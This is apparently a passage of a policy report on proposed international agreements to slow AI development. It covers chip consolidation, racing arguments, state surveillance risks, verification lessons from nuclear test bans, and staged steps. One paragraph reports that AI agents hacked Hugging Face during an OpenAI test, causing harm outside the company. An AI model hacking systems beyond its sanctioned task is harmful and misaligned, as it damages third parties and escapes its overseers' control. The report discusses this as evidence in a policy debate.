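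Companies could resist a treaty even if their chief executives want a slowdown. A slowdown would let a company keep its chips and speed up later. A treaty that consolidated chips and capped their production would threaten the business plans companies relied on when they borrowed money and signed long-term contracts, so investors, cloud companies and chipmakers would have reason to lobby against it.

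### The case for extending the lead

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy want a coalition of democracies to build computing power faster. They argue that the countries hosting the chips will decide how people use AI and what values it reflects. If authoritarian governments pull ahead, they could use AI for repression at home and military dominance abroad. They would also be more likely to silence critics and hide failures, which raises the risk of catastrophic accidents.

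Scher and colleagues reply that a lead in the race doesn't help if nobody knows how to control the resulting system. In their view, any country that built superintelligence with today's methods would endanger everyone, including its own citizens. An essay in Lawfare also objects to the race, arguing that each side has reason to fear the other's progress even if the technology works perfectly, because a country that came second could face annihilation if war broke out.

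The dispute is largely about how the leading side would use its advantage. If a democratic coalition had a lead of several years and used it to solve the safety problems, building more chips first might be safer. A lead of six months would probably be too short, especially if companies used it to compete with one another. Building more chips first would also leave more to consolidate if the coalition later changed its mind.

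### The case against giving states such power

A treaty that gathers chips, monitors training and tracks researchers would give governments tools they could abuse. A government could, for instance, use them to stop a newspaper or an opposition party from running AI. The restrictions might last for decades, long after the people who negotiated them had left office.

Scher and colleagues accept that these powers create a risk of authoritarianism, but think the present path is worse. Without a treaty, they expect a private company to build superintelligence with little public oversight, leaving between one and ten people in control of it. They suggest putting several countries in charge of the controls, defining the new powers narrowly, and requiring transparency. They also note that the American government already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts the publication of nuclear research.

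Their comparison persuades only readers who think superintelligence is likely soon. Someone who expects slower progress would see a new system of surveillance and no disaster averted. Pointing to existing surveillance also does little to reassure people who already think there is too much of it. It would answer part of the objection to let owners appeal to courts and to have the powers lapse unless legislatures renew them. But the lapse could tempt a government to wait out the treaty.

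### The case for lighter rules

The Carnegie Endowment favors sharing tests and safeguards. It notes that China's AI regulations, the most detailed in the world, already require companies to register and test models and have not dramatically slowed innovation. Such rules would cost far less than consolidation and would leave the chips where they are. The Center for American Progress wants the United States and China to work together to gain time, because controls are falling behind what AI can do, and saw the September summit as the place to start.

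Scher and colleagues don't trust tests to give a warning in time, because no one can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. By the time a test revealed the danger, it would be too late to limit training. They also doubt that better defenses would be enough, because biological weapons, for example, may remain much easier to use than to defend against.

Events in 2026 give both sides some support. Aguirre recounts that over the summer, AI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test that OpenAI was running. The test revealed a dangerous ability, as supporters of testing would hope, but it also caused harm outside OpenAI. If future tests find such abilities while companies can still contain them, lighter rules may be enough, but a failure with a much more capable model could be impossible to reverse.

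### How much verification is enough

In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered the United States three on-site inspections a year under a treaty banning all nuclear tests. Washington, which had once asked for about 20, wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors had to visit the site of a suspicious tremor. But the Soviet Union feared that they would spy. Daley stresses that each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept, rather than a technical calculation.

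The difference between three and seven inspections a year might have mattered little. Suppose 100 tremors a year were suspicious and ten of them were secret tests. If inspectors chose at random, three visits would have a 27 percent chance of finding at least one test, and seven visits 53 percent. With only one secret test, the chances would be 3 and 7 percent. With either number of visits, verification would have depended heavily on intelligence agencies choosing the right tremors, or on the Soviet Union not wanting to risk getting caught.

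The United States and the Soviet Union, which also disagreed about inspection procedures, settled for banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Over the following decades, they together carried out more than a thousand underground tests. A treaty that banned those too, with three inspections a year, would very likely have resulted in fewer tests.

Panda and James McKeon, who both have experience with nuclear arms control, urge AI specialists not to design verification around the worst case. Governments find this hard because the worst cases are so frightening, but uncertainty about a rival can also push them into damaging choices. Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator, gave the Senate a more practical standard in 1988. He argued that verification of the INF Treaty was good enough if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to deny the Soviet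 Union the benefit.

For chips, that standard depends on which training run counts as significant. The times below again assume 8-bit arithmetic at half speed.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3.2 years |

If the danger begins around 10^27 FLOP, inspectors could miss a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents for years without much harm, and would have a long time to find one with 10,000. Better algorithms would shorten these times. If the danger begins at 10^24, no realistic inspectorate could find even the 1,000-chip site in time. Scher and colleagues chose the lower number because nobody knows where the danger starts. That caution makes the agreement much harder to verify, and so harder to negotiate.

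Panda and McKeon's advice may also not fully apply to AI. A few hidden warheads would hardly have changed the balance between two countries with thousands, but Daley notes that an AI race might end in a lasting monopoly. A single hidden project could then decide the race, which would give leaders better reasons for worst-case thinking.

Better verification technology may not bring states to agree. The access that inspectors need to reassure one state can expose the other's secrets, and hiding those secrets leaves more doubt about compliance. AI tools that find more cheating would also let inspectors infer more about legitimate work, which could make the host restrict access again. Domestic opponents can then cite the remaining doubt to demand more inspections.

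For this reason Daley examines a smaller bargain, in which the United States and China could still do large training runs but would declare them in advance and let the other side monitor them. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more optimistic about simple methods, arguing that inspectors who work alongside staff, question them and examine the hardware would make an unapproved run extremely hard to hide. That claim is plausible for a declared site, but these inspections wouldn't help at a site nobody had declared.

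### Going in stages

Scher and colleagues propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, then building up to the full agreement. One possible sequence follows.

| Stage | What states would do | What it would test |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Exchange lists of large data centers and total chip holdings | Whether the lists agree with sales records and satellite images |
| Pilot inspections | Admit each other's inspectors to a few commercial sites | Whether inspectors can confirm a count without learning trade secrets |
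| Consolidation | Register all covered clusters, move the small ones and accept permanent monitoring | Whether private owners and armed forces comply |

The first stage would need no new technology and would reveal relatively little, since the largest sites are already visible by satellite. A state that gave false totals would risk exposure before it gained anything from the deal. Participants in the new AI Dialogue could discuss the format of such lists.

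The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 is a good precedent for pilot inspections. American scientists measured a Soviet nuclear test in Kazakhstan, and Soviet scientists measured an American one in Nevada. In 1990, a treaty the two governments had signed in 1974 to limit the size of underground tests entered into force with new verification rules. For chips, each country could let the other spend a few months inspecting one commercial data center that has no military customers. Panda and McKeon propose an exchange between verification experts, which could begin even sooner. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that such cooperation has its own risks, so both governments would want to decide what the experts may share.

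Consolidation is a much larger step than the declarations and pilots before it. Those place almost no burden on owners, whereas consolidation would require new laws, compensation and access to sensitive sites. Governments might stop after the easy steps, as they did with the partial nuclear test ban of 1963. That ban ended most of the radioactive fallout that had alarmed the public, which removed much of the pressure for a complete ban.

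Delay also makes the last stage harder. If the stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, it would rise from 52 million to about 350 million H100-equivalents during two years of declarations and pilots. A hidden 1 percent would then equal 3.5 million H100-equivalents instead of half a million. A staged plan would work better if the first stage also recorded every new chip as it left the factory, so that the number of untracked chips didn't grow while diplomats negotiated the rest.

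### What could change the odds

A serious AI accident might do more than any argument to bring governments to an agreement. *The AGI Awakeness Valley of Doom* describes how a government that suddenly recognized an existential risk could start to consider a treaty with China that had seemed unthinkable. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had a similar effect. Within a year, Washington and Moscow had set up a direct communications link and signed a partial nuclear test ban. But the United States and China would have to see the accident as a shared danger. If one blamed the other, the accident could speed up the AI race.

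Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, though trade will probably take up much of their time. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that they agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for a stable relationship. A commitment in that plan to exchange chip declarations would be a real change. The new Congress could also help by authorizing an American agency to collect such declarations and funding trials of inspection and destruction before any treaty exists.

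Changes in the balance of power could make an agreement more or less likely. If Chinese chipmakers caught up, the United States would have less of a lead to protect, but China would have more chips to give up. The leading country would be less willing to stop if there were clear evidence that its small lead was about to become permanent. A crisis over Taiwan could end the talks, and a war there could destroy the factories that a production cap depends on.
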